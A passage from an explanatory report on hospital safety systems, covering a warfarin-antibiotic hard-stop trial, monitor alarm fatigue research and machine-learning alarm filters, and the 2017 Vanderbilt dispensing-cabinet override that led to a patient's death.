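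The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the new warning, which appeared at once. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour later and persuaded the doctor to change the order, that change would not have counted as a success.

The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end. Fatigue from this warning is an unlikely cause, since the 55 clinicians received 194 warnings in six months, an average of fewer than four each. Clinicians may have learned from one another how to get past the warning, but the researchers did not report why the effect faded.

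### Why the ethics board stopped the trial

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because its members were sure the new warning would work. They thought it might be unethical to give the control group only the hospitals' normal care, without the warning. They allowed the trial on condition that the researchers checked every month for harm.

The checks found four patients in the new warning's group whose treatment had been delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic to prevent infection. Two patients went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, a few weeks early.

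The trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians, but the warning affected only 52 patients. If all four delays occurred among those patients, about one in 13 had a delayed or missed treatment.

The wording of the warning may have contributed, because it allowed for an urgent need for the antibiotic but not for warfarin. If a patient was already taking the antibiotic, the message told the doctor to stop it, after which the warfarin order would go through. A doctor whose patient needed both drugs had no suitable instruction to follow. This was probably common, because warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders in this group.

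The critically ill patient may have qualified for an existing exception if the infection was *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. But the message mentioned only the phone call, and clinicians used the exception just seven times, so the doctor may not have known about it.

The board's decision to stop is debatable. The four patients came to no apparent harm, and the researchers had not yet reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits of the warning outweighed the harm. Monthly checks for delays were always more likely to find harm than benefit, because a delayed drug shows up in the chart within days, while nobody can identify a patient who did not bleed because of a warning. The Australian nurses could also usually see only the harm that a rule did.

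But the board was responsible for the patients in the trial, and the hospitals could also catch the interaction through pharmacists' calls, which they were using again when the results came out in 2010. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, which Strom said was sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV.

### How a rule can meet its target and still harm patients

In the trial, every abandoned order counted as a success, whether or not the patient needed the drug. The order for the patient who waited three days for an antibiotic could therefore have been counted as a success.

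Suppose the warning appears for 100 patients, of whom 80 would do just as well on a different antibiotic and 20 need both drugs now. The measure is 57% if the warning stops 57 orders that are all among the 80, which does no harm. It is also 57% if the warning stops 57% of the orders in each group, in which case about 46 patients benefit and 11 lose a treatment they need.

A higher score can mean worse care. The best possible score for these patients is 80%, because the other 20 orders should go ahead. A hospital that tightened the warning until it scored 100% would deny those 20 patients their treatment.

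The hospital could avoid this by counting patient outcomes, such as bleeding in patients who received both drugs and clots or infections in patients who went without one. That takes longer and needs many more patients, because few people will have any of these problems in a six-month trial. Counting orders is quick and cheap, which helps explain why 58 of the 69 studies in the review by Bell and colleagues did not report patient outcomes. Strom's trial is one of the 11 that did, and the review lists it as having improved prescribing but not patient outcomes.

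### When hard stops work

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. More than three quarters of the studies that measured how clinicians worked, such as what they ordered, found an improvement, and so did more than three quarters of those that measured outcomes, which included things like costs as well as patients' health. Bresnick reports in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* that half of the studies that looked at patients' health found a benefit, including fewer blood clots in injured patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

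Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones. Hard stops worked better in three, and the two kinds worked equally well in the fourth, where they reminded doctors to renew orders for restraining a patient. None compared how often patients were harmed under each kind of warning, the comparison that Strom's trial makes most important.

One comparison found that a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a 2020 review, describes an even stricter approach, in which hospitals removed a test from the ordering system or from the doctor's list. The number of tests and the cost of care fell in every study of this approach.

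A hard stop makes more sense for a repeat blood test than for warfarin. If the software wrongly blocks the test, the doctor can usually phone the laboratory, and the patient loses a few hours. A patient who wrongly goes without a blood thinner for three days may have a stroke. The harm from wrongly blocking an order matters as much as how often the warning is right, though no study in the review tested this directly.

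Alsaidan and colleagues nevertheless recommend hard stops for the most serious drug risks, although Strom's trial had problems using one for such a risk. Their recommendation is reasonable for drug combinations that are almost never justified. Warfarin and the antibiotic were sometimes justified together, so the safety of the hard stop depended on doctors knowing how to get an exception quickly. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a less drastic design at a Japanese hospital, where doctors had to enter a password to override an interaction warning. This slows the doctor down without making anyone wait for a third party.

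How a hospital introduced a hard stop also seemed to affect whether users accepted it. Where they did, researchers credited the hospital for involving users in the design, revising it several times and responding quickly to complaints. In one study, researchers thought users tolerated the hard stop because it rarely appeared. These explanations come from the people who ran the projects, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of hospitals that did and did not take these steps.

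### False entries to get past a required field

Some hard stops are required fields, like the one for the patient's pulse in the Australian digoxin record. Clinicians can easily get around these fields because the software often can't tell whether an entry is true.

In the review by Powers and colleagues, three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that clinicians disliked hard stops and worked around them. In one, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy, for example whether they hoped to cure the patient or only relieve symptoms. Doctors avoided the note template that contained the required field, and they recorded the purpose no more often than before.

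At another hospital, the researchers suspected that staff deliberately entered wrong data in certain fields to avoid triggering the hard stop. The third hospital made doctors complete a pain assessment. Many took the fastest route through it, even if the resulting record was inaccurate or contradicted itself. They felt the assessment added paperwork without improving their decisions.

False entries do more damage than ordinary overrides. A pharmacist who sees a dismissed warning in the log can ask the doctor why she dismissed it, but a value invented to satisfy the software looks like compliance, and the next doctor may base a treatment on it. The hospital's completion rate also rises, so managers may conclude that the requirement is working. Letting users enter "not assessed" would lower the completion rate, but a colleague reading the chart would at least know that the information was missing.

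## Monitor alarms that staff ignore or silence

Unlike an order-entry warning, which appears in front of the doctor who triggered it, a bedside monitor alarm may sound when no clinician is in the room. A nurse then has to leave other work to find out whether anything is wrong, and usually finds nothing that needs treatment.

### What makes a monitor sound

A monitor reads the heart's electrical signal from electrodes stuck to the skin, and usually the blood's oxygen level from a clip on the finger. Many alarms sound when a measurement passes a set limit, for example when the heart rate stays above 130 beats a minute for a few seconds. Other alarms depend on the pattern of beats. For example, the software reports ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly, after six abnormal beats in a row at 100 a minute or faster. Technical alarms signal an equipment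 problem, such as a loose electrode.

Hospitals can also delay some alarms. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes an intensive care unit that lowered its oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 to 15 seconds, so that slight or brief dips no longer set off an audible alarm.

Movement and slipping sensors can produce readings that look like an emergency. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) includes a recording from a patient who was probably brushing their teeth. Six of the seven channels seemed to show ventricular tachycardia. The seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but it was not one of the two channels on the bedside screen.

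Manufacturers make monitors oversensitive because missing a real emergency is worse than sounding a false alarm, according to *SigmaMedStat* (2026), a paper on filtering alarms. Limits tight enough to detect every emergency also set off alarms when a child cries, drinks or coughs. Because emergencies are rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is fairly accurate, as with order-entry warnings.

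Delaying the alert prevents some of these alarms, but staff then learn of emergencies later. Drew and colleagues examined 168 genuine alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. A 30-second delay would have left only those 12 alarms, but all 12 episodes were life-threatening, and staff would have learned of each one half a minute later. A ten-second delay would have cut the number of alarms by 85%, to 25, and still caught all 12.

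### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages on the screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm from one of their monitors about every four minutes.

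Four nurse scientists then reviewed all 12,671 alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to sound. They compared each alarm with all seven channels of the heart signal, and with blood pressure and oxygen readings when available. When two reviewers judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | What sets it off | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
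| Ventricular fibrillation | A fluttering signal without normal beats | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more abnormal beats in a row, 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | The same, at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more abnormal beats in a row, 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 96.7% |
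| All six | | 12,671 | 88.8% |

One patient set off 5,725 of these alarms, which greatly affected the overall figure. This patient's heartbeat produced a weak signal on most channels, so the software kept missing beats and reporting that the heart had slowed or stopped. Even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Only 9% of these false alarms occurred with a poor signal, so nurses could not have prevented most of them by attaching electrodes more carefully. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, the heartbeat that the monitor missed was visible on at least one channel that the software could have used.

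A correct alarm may also need no response. Accelerated ventricular rhythm does not need treatment, so nurses did not have to act even on the 5% of alarms for this rhythm that were correct.

### Do nurses come more slowly after many useless alarms?

Fatigue from on-screen warnings is hard to measure, but researchers can time how long staff take to respond to a monitor alarm. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, placed up to six cameras in patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses, 210 hours in all, half in intensive care and half on a general ward.

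The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. By that standard, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99.0% of those on the ward were not actionable. For alarms of potentially critical types that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the median time until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

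For each alarm, the researchers also counted the useless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours, and grouped the counts into fewer than 30, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. Nurses in both places took longer to come as the count rose.

Fatigue is only one possible explanation. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so a nurse may have been slow because another patient was in trouble. She may also have known that this patient's sensor kept slipping and reasonably expected another false alarm. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four said they had responded faster because of them.

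*Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2017), a larger follow-up by the same group, covered 551 hours with 38 nurses and 100 children and adjusted for several factors at once. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded fastest when they were early in their shifts, had under a year's experience, had only one patient, or had already answered an alarm from that child that needed treatment. It does not list having recently heard fewer useless alarms, so the follow-up only weakly supports the 2015 result. The listed factors fit better with tiredness, workload and what the nurse already knew about the child.

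Nurses in that study also seem to have recognised many of the important alarms. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, and HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses responded to these in about a minute on average.

More recent data from adults also point to a small effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of one more second for high-severity alarms and, if the trend is linear, about 27 more seconds for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm is presumably quicker than checking the patient, so these times are not comparable with those from Philadelphia.

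### What staff do about the noise

Nurses and technicians can silence an alarm from the central station down the corridor, turn down its volume, widen its limits or switch it off, all without dealing with the cause. They can also wait for it to stop or for a colleague to respond. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study in intensive care, observers classed 61.1% of nurses' responses as ineffective, meaning the nurse silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off the alarm without investigating. After training, the share was still 53.06%.

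Some of these actions are permitted in the right circumstances, and hospitals differ on the details. The table applies the usual distinctions.

| Action | Permitted adjustment | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing | After checking the patient | From the central station, without looking |
| Lowering the volume | Within a range the hospital allows | Until staff can't hear it |
| Widening the limits | With whatever approval the hospital requires | Without approval, or beyond safe limits |
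| Leaving it to a colleague | When staff have agreed who will go | When the nurse only hopes that someone will |

Widening a patient's alarm limits is the closest thing monitors have to a permitted exception. The hospital in Philadelphia required a doctor's order for this, a sensible safeguard against nurses who just want quiet. But the nurse has to listen to a useless alarm until the doctor has time to write the order, and silencing it repeatedly is easier than waiting.

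Nurses also fail to change alarm settings that the hospital allows them to adjust. One patient in San Francisco had atrial fibrillation, a lasting irregular heartbeat, with an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the irregular-heartbeat alarm into a silent message. Nobody did, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

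The most dangerous alarms to silence are those that warn of a problem with the monitor itself. On the San Francisco monitors, if a noisy signal lasted long enough, the software stopped checking for dangerous rhythms and sounded a warning. If a nurse silences this warning without fixing the electrode, the monitor will not detect a cardiac arrest from the heart signal.

Failing to notice an alarm differs from all of these because it is not a choice. Drew and colleagues describe a death, widely reported in 2010, in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. No one working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue.

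### Deaths and the accreditor's response

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about alarms in April 2013. According to ECRI, the commission had received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) mentions more than 560 alarm-related deaths in a Food and Drug Administration database over four years. Becker's ASC gives that figure as 566 over five and a half years, from January 2005 to June 2010.

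Both databases depend on people reporting events, and the commission acknowledged that many go unreported, so the true number is probably higher. But staff may not have ignored an alarm in every reported case. The alert also listed default settings that nobody had adjusted for the patient, dried-out electrodes and misplaced sensors as causes.

The commission then made alarm management one of its National Patient Safety Goals for 2014. Hospitals first had to identify which alarms needed attention, and Cleveland Clinic reports that they had until 2016 to put effective policies in place. According to HCPLive, the commission's advice included guidelines on when staff may change the alarm limits for an individual patient. So the commission was asking hospitals to define which adjustments staff could make, as well as to ensure that staff responded to alarms.

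### Boston Medical Center changes the settings

Deborah Whalen and colleagues ran one of the best-known attempts to reduce alarms, a six-week pilot on a cardiology ward at Boston Medical Center, and published the results in 2014. America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014) reports that the ward's 28 monitored patients had been setting off more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or nearly 450 each.

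Most of the alarms were "warning" alarms, a middle level that sounded for things like a slightly slow heart rate. These alarms stopped on their own when the reading returned to normal, and nurses told the hospital's task force that they tended to wait for that to happen or for a less busy colleague to respond. Because nobody had fixed the loose electrode or unsuitable alarm limit, the same alarm soon sounded again.

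ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* describes a hospital's new rule that an alarm could sound only if it needed an immediate response. The hospital turned some warnings into silent messages and raised others, including those for slow and fast heart rates, to the "crisis" level. Crisis alarms did not reset themselves, so a nurse had to go to the patient and either treat the problem or adjust the settings to suit that patient.

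At the same time, the hospital also widened the default heart-rate limits from 50 and 120 to 45 and 130, with doctors' agreement, and nurses began replacing the electrodes every 24 hours. Nurses no longer had to wait for a doctor before changing a patient's limits, but they needed a second nurse to agree and had to obtain the doctor's order afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Audible alarms a week | 87,823 | 9,967 |
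| Heart-rate alarms a week | 62,793 | 3,970 |
| Noise level | 90 decibels | 72 decibels |
| Staff who found the noise acceptable | None | 64% |

The weekly counts come from Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014). Total alarms fell by 89%. When the hospital extended the settings to all 310 monitored beds on its medical and surgical wards, alarms fell by 60%.

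The hospital reported no harm to patients and no incident reports involving heart alarms after the pilot. The evidence for safety is weaker than the evidence that noise fell, because six weeks on 28 beds is too little to detect a rare event, there was no comparison ward, and staff might not file a report about a patient whose heart rate fell to 47 without an alarm. The hospital later told ECRI that its monitored wards had had no incident reports or resuscitation calls since the pilot. With 310 beds, that is hard to believe unless the hospital meant only events involving alarms.

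Because the changes were made together, it is also impossible to say how much each contributed. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* describes a pilot in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit, where changing default settings and retraining nurses was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. The Boston nurses also gained the authority to change alarm limits, which may have made the difference, though intensive care patients are sicker and their monitors are harder to keep quiet.

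Hospitals that agree on Boston's principle can apply it differently. Boston raised accelerated ventricular rhythm to the crisis level so that nurses would see it. Drew and colleagues saw no reason for staff to answer a loud alarm for a rhythm that patients tolerate well and that needs no treatment. Their hospital changed the alarm to a silent message and expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

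### Filtering alarms by machine

Changing defaults affects every patient alike, but three preprints from 2026 use machine learning to try to sort alarms one at a time. *SigmaMedStat* splits a 60-second recording into six pieces and analyses how the signal changes between them. Given one true and one false alarm, it ranks the true one higher about 82% of the time. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, trained a model to both classify the alarm and reconstruct a plausible blood pressure curve, because movement can imitate a dangerous rhythm in the heart signal without a matching change in pressure. The model beat the previous best score on a standard test set by five points.

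Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used the same test set, in which 71% of ventricular tachycardia alarms are false. Their filter can keep an alarm, suppress it or defer the decision. It suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, it would remove about 531 false ones and four genuine ones, raising the genuine share from 29% to about 61%.

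Losing four alarms does no harm if they are three-second episodes that stopped by themselves, but one could be a cardiac arrest. Syed and Yasaei set a 5% limit on the share of suppressed alarms that may be genuine and tried to certify with 95% confidence that the filter stayed under it. They succeeded on the standard split of the data. In a stricter check with separate calibration data, only 1 of 15 runs passed with the settings they had declared in advance, and 8 passed when they chose the settings on other data. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent of one another, but alarms from the same patient are not.

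All three teams worked with recordings, so they could not show how nurses respond to filtered alarms. A filter that removes only false alarms would still leave many that need no action, such as the 156 of 168 genuine ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco that were too brief to treat. To remove those, researchers need to know which alarms led to treatment, and *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that no public dataset routinely records this. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, found only limited evidence that AI monitoring reduces illness or deaths.

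A longer delay is a much simpler filter, and its effect is easy to predict. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of these, but it would also have delayed every longer alarm by 30 seconds, including any for a baby who had stopped breathing.

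## Dispensing cabinet overrides and the 2017 death at Vanderbilt

Hospitals let nurses override the locks on dispensing cabinets because a patient could die in an emergency if a drawer stayed locked. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used the override to look for a sedative. She took out a drug that paralyses the muscles instead and gave it to a patient, who died.

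### From the approved order to the open drawer

To take out a drug, a nurse logs in to the cabinet, selects the patient and chooses the drug from the patient's profile, the list of approved drugs. The drug's drawer opens, and the cabinet records who took the drug and when.

The override brings up a longer list of drugs that the hospital has drawn up in advance for urgent cases. Vanderbilt's policy for high-risk drugs allowed staff to skip the pharmacist's review only if a delay would harm the patient, but the cabinet could not check this and opened the drawer either way.

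Said, Joosub and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that skipping the pharmacist leaves the nurse to judge a complex order alone. An override also makes selecting the wrong line on the screen more dangerous, because the override list includes drugs that nobody ordered for the patient, while the patient's profile lists only drugs that were ordered.

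Cabinets can still make hospitals safer. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 54 papers. In one, errors in selecting and preparing drugs in an Australian emergency department fell from 1.96% to 0.69% after it installed cabinets. Most such studies are observational, and a newer review, *Automated dispensing cabinets and nurse related medication errors* (2026), concludes only that cabinets may support safer care when hospitals introduce them well.

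### How often nurses use the override

Override rates vary widely. Drug Topics' *Toolkit to evaluates automated dispensing station overrides* gives a rate of 0.78% for a group of five American hospitals in early fiscal year 2022. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* (2020), a thesis, reports that a surgical intensive care unit for veterans cut its monthly rate from 7.63% to 2.90% with measures endorsed by ISMP, an American organisation that works to prevent medication errors. Intensive care has more emergencies than most wards, so the two hospital groups' rates are not directly comparable. The drop in the unit's rate doesn't show whether any patient waited longer for an urgent drug.

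One American study in the review by Jung and colleagues tested whether overrides in an emergency department saved time by comparing when each patient received the drug with when the pharmacist approved the order. For about 27% of overridden drugs, the approval came early enough that the nurse could have given the drug at the same time without an override. The other 73% reached patients sooner because of the override, but were not necessarily urgent. A study of a paediatric emergency department, summarised by PSNet, found that overrides were often avoidable and not for emergencies.

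Nurses may override because the pharmacy is slow, or because a doctor has given a spoken order that nobody has entered yet. An ISMP vice president, quoted in the federal inspection report on Vanderbilt, said that staff sometimes took out drugs expecting an order. The nurses described earlier, who regularly fetched morphine before asking for the order, were doing much the same.

Nurses can also get around the cabinet's controls without an override by taking drugs while a colleague is logged in, so the log records the wrong nurse. In a Finnish survey, *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 49 of 52 operating-room nurses agreed that colleagues did this every day, as did 14 of 29 intensive care nurses.

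### The afternoon of 26 December 2017

The most detailed account of the Vanderbilt case is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs America's main public health insurance programmes. It combines a federal inspection report with the hospital's reply. CMS inspectors visited the hospital about ten months after the death.

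Charlene Murphey, 75, had been admitted on 24 December with bleeding in the brain. She was improving, and two days later staff took her to the radiology department for a PET scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order was entered at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49.

The radiology nurses would not give the drug because Murphey would need monitoring afterwards. A technician asked Murphey's nurse whether monitoring was necessary and, by the technician's account, he said no. He was busy, so he passed the task of giving the drug to RaDonda Vaught, a "help-all" nurse who assisted wherever the unit needed her. Vaught was also training a new nurse that day.

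At the cabinet, Vaught searched Murphey's profile for Versed by typing "VE". The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names by default, so she should have looked for midazolam. When Versed did not appear, she pressed the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list while talking to the trainee about a swallowing test. The drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Doctors use such drugs when a machine is breathing for the patient. The cabinet recorded the withdrawal at 2:59.

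Vaught went past several warnings. The cabinet displayed a message that the drug was not in the patient's profile and a red box stating that overrides were for urgent orders. Vecuronium comes as a powder, unlike Versed, which is a liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name on the front. The vial's red cap was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She put the vial in a plastic bag and wrote "Versed" on the bag.

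Radiology did not yet have barcode scanning. Vaught looked for a scanner there, according to a University of Florida summary of the case (2022). She checked Murphey's identity, mixed the powder, injected some of it and left for her next job. She remembered giving one milligram, but inspectors could not establish how much she gave.

Vecuronium stops a patient's breathing but leaves the patient conscious. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether her chest was moving, and they thought she was keeping her eyes closed because of the light. A transport worker found her unresponsive. The emergency call went out at 3:29, half an hour after the cabinet drawer opened. Staff restarted her heart, but the lack of oxygen had damaged her brain. She died at 1:07 the next morning, after doctors withdrew life support.

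Murphey's own nurse discovered the mistake when he looked at the vial. Vaught told the doctors at once and filed an error report that afternoon.

### What Vaught missed and what the hospital had left open

Vaught was responsible for some of the failures. She did not read the name on the vial or question why the drug was a powder when Versed is normally a liquid. She also left the patient unmonitored, which would have been risky even with Versed because it can slow or stop breathing. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that she admitted her part in the error.

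Other failures belonged to the hospital:

- Two letters were enough to bring up a paralysing drug on the override screen, and a nurse who typed a brand name might not find the drug she wanted.
- The hospital classed vecuronium as high-risk, but PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* notes that no specific precautions applied before a nurse removed it by override.
- Scanners had reached some departments but not radiology. A scan would have shown that the vecuronium did not match the order.
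- The medication policies did not say how, or how often, staff should monitor a patient after giving a high-risk drug.
- Vaught's "help-all" role had no job description.

Nurses in other hospitals often skip a scan that they could have done. In radiology, Vaught had no scan to skip.

The override was also unnecessary by the test used in the emergency department study, because a pharmacist had approved the Versed ten minutes earlier and it was available in Murphey's profile as midazolam. The nurse probably had time to ask a colleague, too, since the scan could not start until an hour after a technician had injected Murphey with a radioactive tracer.

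### What witnesses agreed on and what they disputed

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, and her defence was that Vanderbilt's technical problems and procedures had made the error possible. The table separates well-supported facts from claims made at the trial or the earlier nursing board hearing.

| Claim | Evidence | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaught took out vecuronium ten minutes after the pharmacist approved Versed | Cabinet records | No |
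| She did not reread the name on the vial | Her own account | No |
| Radiology had no barcode scanning | Hospital staff's statements to inspectors | No |
| Cabinets were causing delays in late 2017 | Vaught and a former colleague, called by the prosecution | The timing is |
| The hospital had fixed the cabinet problems weeks before the death | The hospital's medication safety officer | Yes |
| Nurses used overrides every day, and the hospital told them to | Vaught | Vanderbilt neither confirmed nor denied it |

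Vaught told the nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." She said nurses could not even get a bag of fluids without an override. Her former colleague Ethan Gulley partly supported this, testifying that all Vanderbilt nurses faced delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get past them. The best evidence of how often nurses used overrides would be the cabinets' logs from those months, which record each one.

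Prosecutors treated the override as central to the charge. According to Michigan Public (2022), they also argued that Vaught must have looked directly at the warning on the cap when she pushed a syringe into the vial. NewsChannel 5's *Trial for RaDonda Vaught, former Vanderbilt nurse, continued into second day* reports that a state investigator showed the jury a vial and its labels.

If Vaught was right about the daily overrides, the red box no longer worked as a warning. Suppose the nurses on a unit take 1,000 drugs from the cabinet in a week, eight of them for emergencies. If they override only for those eight, the red box appears only when a nurse is doing something unusual, and a supervisor has time to ask about each case. If they override 76 times, roughly the rate on the veterans' unit before its changes, about nine in ten overrides are routine. Nurses then learn to press through the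 box, and a supervisor reading the log can't pick out the dangerous override.

This can explain why a nurse would ignore the red box, but it does not explain well why a nurse would miss the paralysing-agent warning on the vial's cap. Nurses who fetch fluids by override every day do not see that warning each time, so it should still have stood out.

### The conviction

Vanderbilt fired Vaught on 3 January 2018 for not following the five rights, according to a timeline from UTCLE, the University of Texas's legal education programme. It then reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing the death publicly. KFF Health News reports that the hospital did not tell state or federal regulators about the error, although the law required it to, and that the death certificate listed the cause as natural. The case became known only after an anonymous tip to regulators in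 October 2018.

CMS declared that patients were in "immediate jeopardy". It threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement on 9 December, as Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error* reports. On 29 November the agency accepted the hospital's plan of correction, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

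The state first closed Vaught's case without action, but later revoked her nursing licence. On 25 March 2022, a jury convicted her of gross neglect and negligent homicide, a lesser offence than the reckless homicide prosecutors had charged. In May, a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. An investigator testified that the state health department thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but the department did not penalise the hospital.

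Prosecutors argued that the nurse had recklessly opened the cabinet and bypassed repeated warnings. Critics replied that punishing one nurse leaves in place the system that allowed the mistake, as a doctor named Ranney argues in The Hospitalist's *Are all medical errors now crimes?* AORN (2022), the American association of operating-room nurses, said the case had a chilling effect and asked how many nurses would now risk reporting their own errors.

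### What Vanderbilt changed

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list on 1 March 2018 but kept a similar drug, rocuronium. Doctors use rocuronium to relax the muscles when they have to insert a breathing tube quickly, and the hospital judged that a delay would be more dangerous than the chance of a mix-up. When inspectors visited the same intensive care unit that November, a pharmacist could still type "RO", choose rocuronium and open a drawer with three vials in it. An orange label on the bin warned that the drug stops breathing. Barcode scanning in radiology was still pending.

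After the inspection, the hospital changed the search on the override screen. From 27 November 2018, typing a paralysing drug's name no longer brought it up. Staff had to type "PARA", which listed only the four paralysing agents, and signs on the cabinets explained this. A doctor who needs rocuronium can still get it fast, but a nurse looking for Versed is very unlikely to reach it by accident. The search term depends on local drug names, since in Britain "PARA" would also find paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen.

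The hospital also required staff to monitor patients after giving high-risk drugs. If a patient needed continuous monitoring and no clinician was available to take over, the person who had brought the patient had to stay. After 3 December, clinical staff could not start a shift until they had completed training, and for three months nursing leaders reviewed five patients' charts a week on every unit. The reviewers could check whether staff had recorded their monitoring, but they were unlikely to find cases in which a nurse had noticed a wrong drug and put it back. In a 2024 article on the hospital's plan, Tanios and Degnan argue that paralysing drugs need a process that also identifies near misses.

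### Longer searches and narrower overrides

ISMP recommends restricting overrides to justified situations under each hospital's own rules, according to Aguasca Adrover, Galindo San Segundo and colleagues in *Analyzing override patterns in automated dispensing systems in a clinical unit*. ISMP also recommends that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name in an override search, as does a 2022 article about a cabinet-related death, which is included in the review by Jung and colleagues. The article also proposes limiting brand names and removing paralysing drugs from cabinets so that only trained staff can reach them.

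A five-letter search would have prevented this mix-up, because "VERSE" does not match vecuronium. It would not prevent all of them, because hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and hydrocortisone, a steroid, both begin with "hydro". American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* describes a hospital system that adopted the longer search. Before the change, its project team held focus groups with nurses, who thought good preparation and training would help to limit delays. The team also identified the units that used overrides most, which included the emergency department and the anaesthesia recovery unit. Nurses in these units may have to spell an unfamiliar name in a hurry, so a hospital needs to test the change there first.

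The review by Jung and colleagues also proposes having the user choose a reason for the override, so that the cabinet offers only drugs suited to that reason. Vaught would then have had to say that she needed to paralyse a patient before she could select vecuronium. This could work better than another warning because it removes the wrong drug from the list. But staff might learn to choose whichever reason gives the longest list, much as nurses choose the first reason on a scanner's menu.

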